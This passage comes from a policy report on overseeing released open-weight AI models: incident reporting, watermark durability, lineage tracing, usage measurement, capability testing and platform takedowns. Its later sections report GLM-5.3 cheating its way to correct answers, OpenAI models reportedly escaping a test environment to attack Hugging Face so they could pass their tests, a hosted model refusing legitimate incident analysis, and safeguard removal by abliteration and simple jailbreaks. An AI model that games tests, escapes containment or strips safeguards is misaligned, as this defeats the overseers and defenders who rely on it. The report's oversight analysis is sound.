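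Official reporting doesn't guarantee good data either. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports to the FDA on AI devices and found much of the information missing, vague or inaccurate, even though these products have known manufacturers.

The small number of recorded incidents is another limit. The AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That is fewer than in the invented database in the Heron example, and many models would have fewer than three cases of any one harm.

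Abraham and colleagues also checked how well the database reflects events in the one area where they had a good official record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database was almost unrelated to the number of official collision reports (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). The database had no self-driving incidents in more than half of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. The two sources don't measure quite the same thing, since newspapers ignore minor bumps. Disproportionality analysis can also tolerate missing reports if they are missing evenly, but journalists are unlikely to ignore every company's accidents equally. *Whose Risks Count?* warns that incident databases contain too many cases involving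 large, English-speaking organisations. A little-known derivative may therefore cause harm that the database never records.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method for analyzing reports collected directly from the people affected. It tests whether any group sends more reports about a system than its share of the system's users would predict. The analyst can repeat the test as each report arrives, with safeguards against the extra false alarms that repeated testing would cause. In trials on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data.

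The calculation also allows for differences in how readily people report. If a group sends 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as average to report a given harm, its true risk is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). The same reasoning could apply to derivatives of an open-weight model, by comparing each one's share of reports with its share of use. This would come closer to measuring risk than the PRR does, but it would require an estimate of how much people use each derivative, including on their own machines.

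## Tracing models, measuring their use and testing them after release

Reports on open-weight models often don't name the model, and usage figures for each model are poor. Investigators can try to fill both gaps by working out which model wrote a text and measuring how much people use each model. They can also test released models without waiting for a complaint.

### Watermarks in a model's output

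A drug maker prints a batch number on each packet so that, if a production run is contaminated, the company can look up where those packets went and pharmacists can check their shelves. A file hash can identify model weights in a similar way, but only for someone who has the file. A clerk who receives a fraudulent email written by a model has only the output, and so cannot use a hash to identify the model.

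A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that readers do not notice but a computer can detect. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a common design, a formula with a secret key sorts the vocabulary into green and red tokens before each choice, and the model becomes more likely to choose a green one. Anyone with the key can later repeat the sorting and count the green tokens.

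If a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, and a text of *T* tokens contains *g* green ones, the detector calculates how far *g* exceeds the number that chance would produce:

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) ÷ √[γ(1 − γ)*T*]

If γ is a quarter, an ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens. A text of that length with 80 green tokens has a *z* of 4.9, which almost never happens by chance. A 20-token text message with the same proportion has 8 green tokens against an expected 5, and its *z* is only about 1.5. A short scam message could therefore easily escape detection.

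The operator of a hosted model can add a watermark in the software that chooses the tokens. People who run an open-weight model control that software, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights. The developer can train the model to imitate the token choices of a watermarked version. Another method, GaussMark, adds a little random noise to some of the weights, and the developer keeps a record of the noise. An investigator needs only the key to check a text for the first kind of watermark. Checking for GaussMark requires both the recorded noise and the weights, because the investigator has to calculate how small changes in the weights would affect the probability of the text.

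Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested how well such watermarks survive the changes that people routinely make to open models. They watermarked Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, altered it in several ways and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with each version. They set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of texts without a watermark. The table shows the share of watermarked texts the detector caught.

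| Change to the model | Imitation watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to half a byte per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Setting half of the weights to zero | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merger with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

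Compression does little damage to these watermarks because it is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same. Casper and colleagues cite this study when they list compression among the changes that can make watermarks undetectable, but its results show very little loss. Ordinary fine-tuning does far more damage, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. If Kimi K2.5 had carried such a watermark, NVIDIA's compressed version would probably have kept it, while Cursor's long additional training might well have erased it.

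The merger in this test is harsher than most real ones, since people usually merge models that descend from the same release and would all have started with the watermark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic mergers on a newer Llama model. At each training step, the researchers also temporarily mixed the model with its unmarked original and adjusted the weights so that the mixture would still produce the watermark. This raised detection after merging by an average of 25 percentage points compared with ordinary imitation training. The improvement matters because merging is common, with over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face.

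Fine-tuning still makes watermarks much harder to detect. With a stricter detector that wrongly flags only 1% of texts, Scharff and colleagues found that detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. A watermark would therefore tend to be weakest on the subject a specialised derivative is mostly used for. Medical advice, for example, would probably be the hardest output to trace from a model fine-tuned on medical texts.

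Longer training makes a watermark somewhat more resistant to fine-tuning. In an experiment on a small model, Gloaguen and colleagues increased the watermark training from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector still caught 91% of texts, compared with 66% after the shorter training. After fine-tuning on general web text, the improvement was smaller, from 73% to 84%. Training on this scale would be expensive for a large model and may not work as well.

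False alarms also matter when most of the texts under investigation come from other sources. Suppose police check 1,000 fraudulent emails, of which Heron, the invented model from the signal-detection example, wrote 100. At the 5% false-alarm rate, the detector would identify 99 of Heron's emails and wrongly flag 45 others if the watermark were intact. If the fraudsters used a version of Heron fine-tuned for 500 steps on web text, it would identify only about 35 of Heron's emails and still flag 45 others, so most of the matches would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of Heron's emails. Editing a text can also weaken the watermark.

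Even a perfect match would identify only the original release, because every downloaded copy carries the same watermark. In drug terms, it would identify the active ingredient but not the batch. Analysts could still group more reports by base model and recover some of the signals lost when fraud reports omit the model's name, but they would not know who used the model or which derivative was at fault.

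### Finding a model's parent

Investigators with access to a suspect model may want to know where it came from. A developer can prepare for this by training the model to answer certain secret questions in a distinctive way. Investigators then only have to ask the model those questions, so the method can work on an app whose maker will not reveal its weights. Other methods leave a signature in the weights, and checking for it requires a copy of the file. Casper and colleagues report that some of these marks resist removal quite well, but that none is reliable against every combination of later changes.

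Investigators can also trace a model through similarities that nobody deliberately added. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights remain close to its parent's. Two models trained separately from random starting points do not match in this way. Statistical tests can use this difference to judge whether one model descends from another, and researchers have reconstructed family trees from weights alone. Investigators can run these tests without the developer's cooperation, but most of the tests require both models' weights. Researchers have recently proposed a version that requires only the models' outputs.

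Merged models are hard to trace with these methods because they have several parents, and most researchers assume only one. A model trained from scratch on another model's answers is also hard to recognise, since it may behave like its source but have entirely different weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can make the comparison even harder.

Tracing the lineage of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, according to Casper and colleagues, and thousands of new models can arrive in a day. But incident staff rarely need the full lineage. They could compare a suspect file with a few dozen popular base models, and each comparison takes little computing. A hosting platform could run the same check on each derivative that becomes popular and correct the parent model listed on its page. This would be a good use of a modest budget, even if it missed merged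 and deliberately disguised models.

More ambitiously, developers could issue a mathematical proof of how they trained a model, which later users could check without seeing the training data. For large models, the proof still requires too much computation to be practical. Developers may not be using the simpler methods much either, since Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing methods in the technical reports of the leading open-weight models they examined.

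### What a download count measures

To turn reports into a rate, investigators need to know a product's exposure, meaning how many people use it and how much. Drug regulators can estimate this from sales and prescriptions, because each packet holds a known number of doses. The nearest equivalent for open weights is the download count, but nobody knows how many answers one download will produce.

Download counts are also imprecise. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the platform counts every request for certain files, including requests that check a file without downloading it. By default, it counts requests for a small settings file instead of the weights. A program that checks this file at startup can therefore add to the count every time it runs, even if its owner downloaded the model only once.

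*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses a cleaner measure of downloads. The researchers, several of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to the platform's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Their dataset covers 851,000 of the platform's 1.88 million models but 97.6% of all downloads, or about 2.2 billion.

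Automated downloads remained a problem. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, have automatic tests that download a small, old model called OPT-125M, although hardly anyone uses it for anything else. The researchers therefore limited much of their analysis to downloads made within a year of a model's release. This is sensible for measuring current popularity, but safety work also needs to track old models that people still use, because old products can go on causing harm for a long time, as the history of drug withdrawals shows.

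The researchers sometimes counted a derivative's downloads under its own name and sometimes under its base model. Incident investigators would need both figures. Groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, such as lmstudio-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models, and a developer that looked only at its own page would miss all of those. Trained staff checked the parentage of only 2,875 models, which account for about half of all downloads. For the rest, investigators would have to rely on the uploader's description.

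The dataset covers only models that were still public when the researchers collected it, so it would miss any model its developer had already withdrawn. Hosting platforms could keep the download history of every model they take down, which would show at least roughly how far each one had spread.

No platform can count the copies that people pass between their own machines, or the answers that each copy produces. Suppose Heron and another invented model, Wren, each have 50,000 downloads, with 20 fraud reports for Heron and five for Wren. Heron looks four times as risky per download. But if companies serve Heron to four million people and Wren to 200,000, Heron has five reports per million users and Wren has 25. The researchers describe download figures as "at best proxies for real usage" and recommend using them for broad trends rather than precise comparisons.

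### What companies that run models could add

Companies that run open-weight models for customers can measure use much better than a hosting platform. Each could publish monthly totals of customers, requests and tokens for every model it runs, along with the model's file hash and base model. These totals would reveal little about any individual, though a company might have to leave out very small groups. If a company has only three customers in a country using a particular medical model, even a total could expose one of them.

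OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, already publishes usage rankings. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects them as a general measure because the service offers a limited choice of models to a limited group of users. Its figures also overrepresent models that customers cannot reach through another service. Totals from a dozen large hosts would be more representative, but a customer who used three hosts would be counted three times, and the hosts could not remove the duplicates without sharing customers' identities.

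Finding out what people use a model for intrudes further on their privacy. Someone, or another model, has to read the conversations, which may contain medical details or business secrets. A host can limit the intrusion by classifying a small random sample of conversations on its own servers, reporting only the totals and then deleting the sample. Some customers would still object, and those with the most to hide could run the model on their own machines instead. Host data would therefore be a much better guide to ordinary use than to deliberate misuse.

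### Active surveillance of medicines

Drug regulators have a well-developed way to study private records without collecting them in one place. After a 2007 law required the FDA to look actively for drug risks instead of only waiting for reports, the agency built a system called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers, in a shared format. The FDA writes a program that defines a drug, a harm and a comparison group. Each organisation runs it on its own records and normally sends back only summary results, which the FDA combines.

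This gives the FDA the exposure figures that spontaneous reports lack. For example, after the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in the United States in 2010, the agency received many reports of serious bleeding. It used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an older blood thinner, and found no higher rate of bleeding on dabigatran. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding with a new drug. But the comparison barely adjusted for differences between the patients, and a later FDA study of older people found more bleeding in the stomach and bowel on dabigatran.

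Companies that run AI models could copy much of this arrangement. They could agree on a common format for their logs and let a safety agency send them all the same question, such as how often each model had recommended more than a certain dose of a children's painkiller. The companies would keep the conversations and send the agency only totals.

Hosts have no record of what happens after a model answers. A host can see that a model recommended 50 millilitres of painkiller, but not whether the mother gave that dose or her son fell ill. An insurer, by contrast, can see that a patient collected a prescription in March and went to hospital with a bleed in April. A Sentinel for AI could therefore count dangerous answers but seldom injuries. Connecting answers to injuries would require linking chat logs to medical records, which few people would accept without explicit consent. A study of volunteers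 might do this on a small scale. Neither a Sentinel for AI nor a volunteer study would cover people who run models offline, unless they chose to take part.

### Testing the exact file

Testing works equally well however people run an open-weight model, because the investigator has her own copy. This also makes it easier to examine the version that caused an incident. A company can change or retire a hosted model, and outsiders may then be unable to examine the earlier version, whereas an investigator who knows the hash of an open-weight file can test that exact file years later. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this permanence among the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), since users can rely on a model that its provider cannot alter or discontinue.

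In that study, AISI tested how well two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and DeepSeek V4-Pro, could attack computer systems. It gave them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest suited a technically minded beginner, and the hardest would normally need an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted Anthropic model released four months earlier.

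AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones in this field, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so success there would not guarantee success against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and a determined attacker might.

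The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examined GLM-5.2 separately. Z.AI released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. It also found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. Because the two government bodies ran their own tests, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Anyone repeating such tests should record the file hash and the settings, because the same weights can perform well or badly depending on how a host runs them.

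Z.AI published the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, on 25 August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release, the developer adjusted the time limit in one of its cyber tests for each model's speed instead of using clock time. Outsiders with the weights can rerun a test like this under an ordinary time limit to see whether the result holds.

Five weeks after GLM-5.3 was released, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic published their own tests of it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected users because it could build complete attacks on software without human help. They found that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 produced 50 working attacks in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference that could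 easily be due to chance.

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it had an interest in this comparison. But other researchers could check the findings on GLM-5.3, and CAISI had already ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September.

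The safeguard figures matter less than the model's abilities when misuse is deliberate. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave the model some credit for resisting manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who run the weights themselves can bypass the safeguards. A high refusal rate is more useful against casual misuse and on hosted services that keep the safeguards in place.

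Tests can also reveal behaviour that no user would think to report. Someone who sees only a correct answer, for example, probably won't notice that the model cheated to get it. The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at some multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so evaluators need to check how it reached its answers as well as count the correct ones.

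### From what a model can do to how much harm it does

According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster. But it is weak evidence that the model is harmless, because a month is a short time, victims may not yet have discovered some attacks, and investigators can seldom tell which model an attacker used.

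The tests cannot settle the question either. A success rate of 50 in 410 shows that the model can build attacks under test conditions. The number of real attacks also depends on how many people try and how often, how good their targets' defences are, and whether they would have succeeded with another tool. The tests measure none of these factors, and people who run the model offline leave no central record of their attempts.

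Accidents are easier to estimate, because the people involved have no reason to hide. In the overdose example, the compressed model gave the tenfold dose in eight of 100 trials. If hosts reported that people asked it similar questions 5,000 times a month, investigators could expect about 400 dangerous answers in that time. They would still have to find out how many parents followed the advice, perhaps through a survey, and allow for parents who used the model offline. The estimate would be rough, but a regulator could act on it much sooner than if it waited for families to send in reports.

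Defenders against misuse can act on a test result even without an estimate of harm. AISI treats the gap between hosted and open-weight models as time to prepare. If a hosted model can already find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, the hospital may have only four to seven months to fix it before anyone can download a model with the same ability and no enforceable safeguards.

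## Hosted takedowns

When tests or incident reports show that a released model is dangerous, the quickest remedy is usually a takedown. The site that stores the weights removes them, or a company that runs the model for customers stops offering it. These are among the easier of the five acts of withdrawal because the servers belong to known companies that anyone can contact. Existing copies keep working, so the value of a takedown depends on how many people it keeps from getting the model and what they would have done with it.

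### Who can remove what

Uploaders can delete their own copy of a model without proving harm, and a hosting platform can remove any copy on its servers that breaks its rules. Hugging Face's April 2025 content policy bans all sexual material involving minors, sexual content made without explicit consent, and content designed to break into computer systems or generate malicious code. Uploaders must also try to minimise the risk that their models could produce child abuse or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, last checked the policy in October 2026.

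The policy calls for immediate action on clear violations, but Hugging Face also has milder options. According to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, it can ask the uploader to change the model, remove it from the rankings, label it "Not for All Audiences", restrict interactions or suspend the account. The label does little to restrict access because visitors can click past the warning.

Gating, as Hugging Face calls it, is a stronger measure that requires people to accept the uploader's conditions before they can download the files. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists it among the steps the company considers when users flag a model as high risk, along with asking the uploader to make the model private. Gating can also give the uploader a list of who has the model, so a developer that later found a fault could write to everyone on it. But it does little good if the uploader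 wants to spread a harmful tool, because the uploader sets the conditions.

Anyone can report a model to Hugging Face. According to its *Moderation* page, each report opens a public discussion, where other users can add evidence. These users also learn that the model may soon be removed, so anyone who wants a copy has time to save one.

The policy has a separate procedure for copyright. An owner can send a takedown notice for a file, the uploader can dispute it, and the owner then has 14 US business days to take legal action. This procedure would suit stolen weights, but it hardly helps against a harmful derivative if the original developer's licence allowed people to modify and share the model.

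If Hugging Face deletes a model, companies such as Fireworks AI can go on serving it to customers from the copy they already have.

### WizardLM-2: deleted within hours

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model they had fine-tuned from an open-weight model by the French company Mistral AI. They deleted it a few hours later. The team, WizardLM, apologised on Hugging Face and said it had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing required for new models. This testing measures how often a model produces insults, threats and similar language. The team promised to finish the test quickly and re-release the model.

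By then several people had saved the weights. They re-uploaded them to Hugging Face and GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One copy belongs to the user alpindale, whose *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page has shown 9,808 downloads in one month.

OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, also kept WizardLM-2 available. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" because it planned to substitute better versions under the same name. A customer who got a harmful answer might therefore have reported a name that didn't identify the model. According to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B (nitro)* page, no company has served the model through OpenRouter since 18 November 2026, 31 months after Microsoft deleted it.

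OctoAI, which was selling access to WizardLM-2, had another company, Vijil, run the kind of test that Microsoft had missed. The model scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the Mistral model it came from. OctoAI had an interest in a good result, and the test covered offensive language but not help with crime. Still, the result suggests that the copies did little harm of the kind Microsoft was supposed to check for. Pulling an untested model was a sensible precaution, but Microsoft had not announced any evidence that it was dangerous.

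According to OctoAI, the deletion also led to a surge of interest from people on Reddit who presumed that the model was toxic and wanted it for that reason. Total use may still have fallen, because many people get models from the developer's own page and never look for a copy elsewhere. Nobody can measure any drop, because nobody knows how many people would have used the model if Microsoft had left it up.

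### Models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face

Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. Payment companies had pressured it because people were using these models to make pornography of women without their consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of Civitai and Hugging Face, cites an estimate that 99% of sexual deepfakes target women and girls.

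Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and some of its users spent that time saving them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a chat group with hundreds of members, some of whom shared a program for moving the files to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them.

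The reporter found the re-uploaded models because two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had recorded the names and hashes of the models Civitai deleted. By July 2025, more than 5,000 of these were on Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so up to about a tenth had reappeared there, not counting any copies the reporter missed.

Hugging Face could have used the same list of hashes to block exact copies as people uploaded them. This would have missed altered files, but these users were building an archive and wanted exact copies. The larger obstacle was that the two platforms had different rules. Hugging Face banned sexual content made without consent but had no explicit rule against models of real people, and 404 Media got no reply when it asked what the company would do. Drug regulators have the same problem when one country withdraws a medicine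 and neighbouring countries still sell it.

Advance notice is fair to uploaders, some of whom may have done nothing wrong, but a platform would do better to disable access to a dangerous model first and hear objections afterwards. The platform can't retrieve copies people make while it waits, and it can restore access within minutes if the model proves harmless.

### How much a takedown can prevent

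Suppose people would download a harmful model 100,000 times a month for 18 months if it stayed on the platform, for a total of 1.8 million downloads. The platform removes it after one month, and people then download copies elsewhere at 10% of the earlier rate. That makes 100,000 downloads in the first month and 10,000 in each of the other 17, or 270,000 in total, so the takedown averts 85% of the downloads. If the platform waits six months, the total is 720,000 and the takedown averts 60%.

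More generally, if the platform acts after *t* months and copies carry a share *r* of the earlier traffic:

share averted = (1 − *r*) × (18 − *t*)/18

| Takedown after | Copies carry 10% | Copies carry 30% | Copies carry 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 66% | 47% |
| 6 months | 60% | 47% | 33% |
| 12 months | 30% | 23% | 17% |

The 10% figure is invented, and publicity like WizardLM-2's could make the real one higher. But in this example, even a late or incomplete takedown prevents a fair number of downloads. The existence of copies elsewhere is therefore not a good reason for a platform to leave up a model it could remove today.

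Demand is rarely that steady. If half of the 1.8 million downloads came in the first month, a takedown at the end of that month would prevent only 45%. A platform therefore needs to act fastest on popular new releases, which it has had the least time to collect evidence about.

The calculation also counts downloads, which are a poor guide to harm because one download can reach many users. A company can serve a million customers from a single copy, and one person can upload a copy for thousands of others. Weights can also spread through file-sharing networks, which no single company controls.

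People who want the model for a crime will probably search harder than everyone else. A takedown after one month prevents 85% of downloads overall, but only 47% of downloads by these people if half of them find a copy elsewhere, and none if all of them do. Takedowns therefore work best against harm by people who would not bother to look for a copy, and for some kinds of abuse there are a great many such people.

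### Tools that run in a browser

Hugging Face also lets people use models without downloading them. With its Spaces feature, anyone can publish a small web app that others run in their browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined how easily people could use these apps to make sexual images of others without their consent.

The researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had GLM-5.2 read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these showed signs of checking the output, usually with a filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. None checked what users typed or uploaded. The researchers then asked each of the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied with a single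 plain request.

To find out what people wanted from image-editing Spaces, researchers published their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in a picture. Nearly all the targets were women, and 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, concerned a minor.

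Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high, because someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and removing duplicates would not catch every such attempt. Bouchaud and Semenzin also used a model to classify the requests and checked only some of its answers by hand. But even half that share would mean heavy demand for abusive images on a mainstream site, much of it from people using whatever free tool they found. Removing those tools would make it harder for them to create such images.

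Two days after the audit appeared, US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face. Her letter, which Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, cites press reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. In France, the children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police service that takes reports of illegal content, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

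Taking down a Space requires much less than inspecting every request, which Hugging Face may be right that it can't do for 1.5 million Spaces that all run their own code. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can make such images. Hugging Face could run a similar test on each popular Space, repeat it whenever the code changed and disable any Space that failed. The EU's ban on AI systems that make these images, which took effect on 2 December 2026, gives it another reason to try, though it may be hard to decide how to divide responsibility between the platform and whoever built the Space.

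Disabling a Space leaves the underlying model available to download, but the takedown is still useful because most people who type a request into a free web page will not install an image model at home. Some will, and others will find a different website.

### One GLM-5.3 derivative removed, others left up

Before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). People soon published versions without the safeguards. One method of removing the safeguards, abliteration, builds on a 2024 discovery by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model much more willing to answer.

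In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found similar models still hosted there in November. The removed model's uploader also offered another GLM-5.3 derivative without safeguards, subject to access conditions, and claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader's version was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and came with a claim that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

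The policy leaves room for this inconsistency. It bans models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code, but someone who removes a model's safeguards may have neither purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". More than 6,500 models with tags indicating missing safeguards were on the platform in July. Most of their users may well want only violent fiction or frank answers about drugs, but that defence doesn't apply to a version advertised for ransomware.

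Hugging Face has been inconsistent about which models it removes. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but kept equivalent ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder justified one removal partly by a rule against impersonation without consent, which would apply equally to the Biden models. When a reporter sent the company links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

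Uneven enforcement does more damage than missing a few files. If a platform acts mainly on names and descriptions, uploaders will choose blander ones, as the people who copied Civitai's models did. If it acts mainly on press enquiries, models that no journalist has noticed will stay up. Stokel-Walker also mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, where NVIDIA publishes its own derivatives. Outsiders will want to know that the platform applies its rules to its owner too.

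A platform could be more consistent by considering what a derivative can do as well as what its uploader calls it. Removing the safeguards from a small, old model adds little danger, since the model was never much use to an attacker. Removing them from GLM-5.3, which led CAISI's ranking of open-weight models for cyberattacks, adds more. Anthropic found that without its safeguards, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. With thousands of such derivatives to check, reviewers could start with those based on the most capable models.

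Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, makes the best argument for takedowns. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. A takedown means that criminals must again do some of the work the uploader had done for them.

### When defenders need the model

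Hugging Face itself needed an open-weight model in July 2026, when an intruder got into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent, which reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with its publicly hosted models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI then announced that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to find out how to pass their tests.

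Fortune (2026) reports that the agent had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, far too many for staff to read quickly. Hugging Face first tried to analyse them with a leading American company's hosted model. Such an analysis involves submitting large amounts of material from the real attack, as Boudier, a Hugging Face employee, explains in the guide *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026). To a safety filter this can look like an attacker asking for help, and the hosted model refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The security team instead used GLM-5.2 to detect what the agent was doing and work out how far it had got.

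This is only one case, and Hugging Face had a strong incentive to publicise it because its business depends on open models. It is still good evidence that the weights have a legitimate use that a hosted service may not support. The defenders had to respond quickly to an attack already under way, and because they ran their own copy of the model, nobody else's filter could block them.

Taking down a general model like GLM-5.2 could hurt defenders more than attackers. If the main platforms had removed it a week earlier because government tests showed it was good at attacking computers, Hugging Face might have kept a copy. A hospital hit by a similar attack probably would not have had one, while a criminal group that had planned its attack for months could already have saved the weights.

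Companies that host models could weaken this objection by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. This would help a large firm with a security department more than a small organisation that doesn't consider the problem until it is attacked.

Defenders lose less when a specialised derivative is removed, because they can still get the original. They still lose something, since Hugging Face lacked a model that week that would not refuse, which is what the makers of abliterated models offer. But the ordinary version of GLM-5.2 did the job, and a security team that needs fewer refusals can ask for access to a gated version.

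Takedowns also hinder researchers, who need the exact file to reproduce a reported fault or trace a derivative to its parent. A platform can meet most of this need by keeping a private copy of each model it removes, along with the hash, and letting approved investigators download it under access conditions. It should not do this for models made to produce child abuse images; possessing such models is illegal in some countries.

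Hugging Face could reasonably treat the GLM models differently on these grounds. The case for leaving GLM-5.2 up is strong because it has many honest users and too many copies for deletion to stop a serious attacker. A derivative advertised for ransomware has few honest users who could not use the original instead, so the platform would lose very little by removing it on the day somebody reports it.

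## Advisories and successor releases

A takedown does not affect copies of a faulty model that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish an advisory to warn these users, or release a corrected version and hope they switch to it. Both remedies depend on users, who may never hear of the fault or may want to keep it. A company whose medicines app gives wrong doses has good reason to act on a warning, but someone who uses a model to write ransomware may use such a warning to find out which version to keep.

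### Letters to doctors and boxed warnings

Drug regulators have sent out safety warnings for decades, often as letters. In Ireland, the regulator approves the text and the drug company emails and posts it to the relevant doctors and pharmacists (Chatzi, 2026, *Improving patient safety through medicine risk communication*). A boxed warning reaches doctors through the drug's label instead. In January 2005, the FDA required one on every antidepressant because the drugs may be associated with suicidal thoughts in people under 18. According to The Hospitalist, companies also had to include the warning in their television and print advertising.

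Many health workers miss these messages. Chatzi cites a British survey of 267 doctors, nurses and pharmacists, conducted twelve weeks after a change to one medicine's licence. Fewer than two-thirds knew about the change, and only half seemed to have acted on it. Just 1% had learned of it from a letter, while about three-quarters had heard from their employer or another professional source. In a separate study, Danish family doctors told interviewers that they distrusted the letters because drug companies sent them. They also saw the letters as legal documents, useful mainly for deciding whom to blame.

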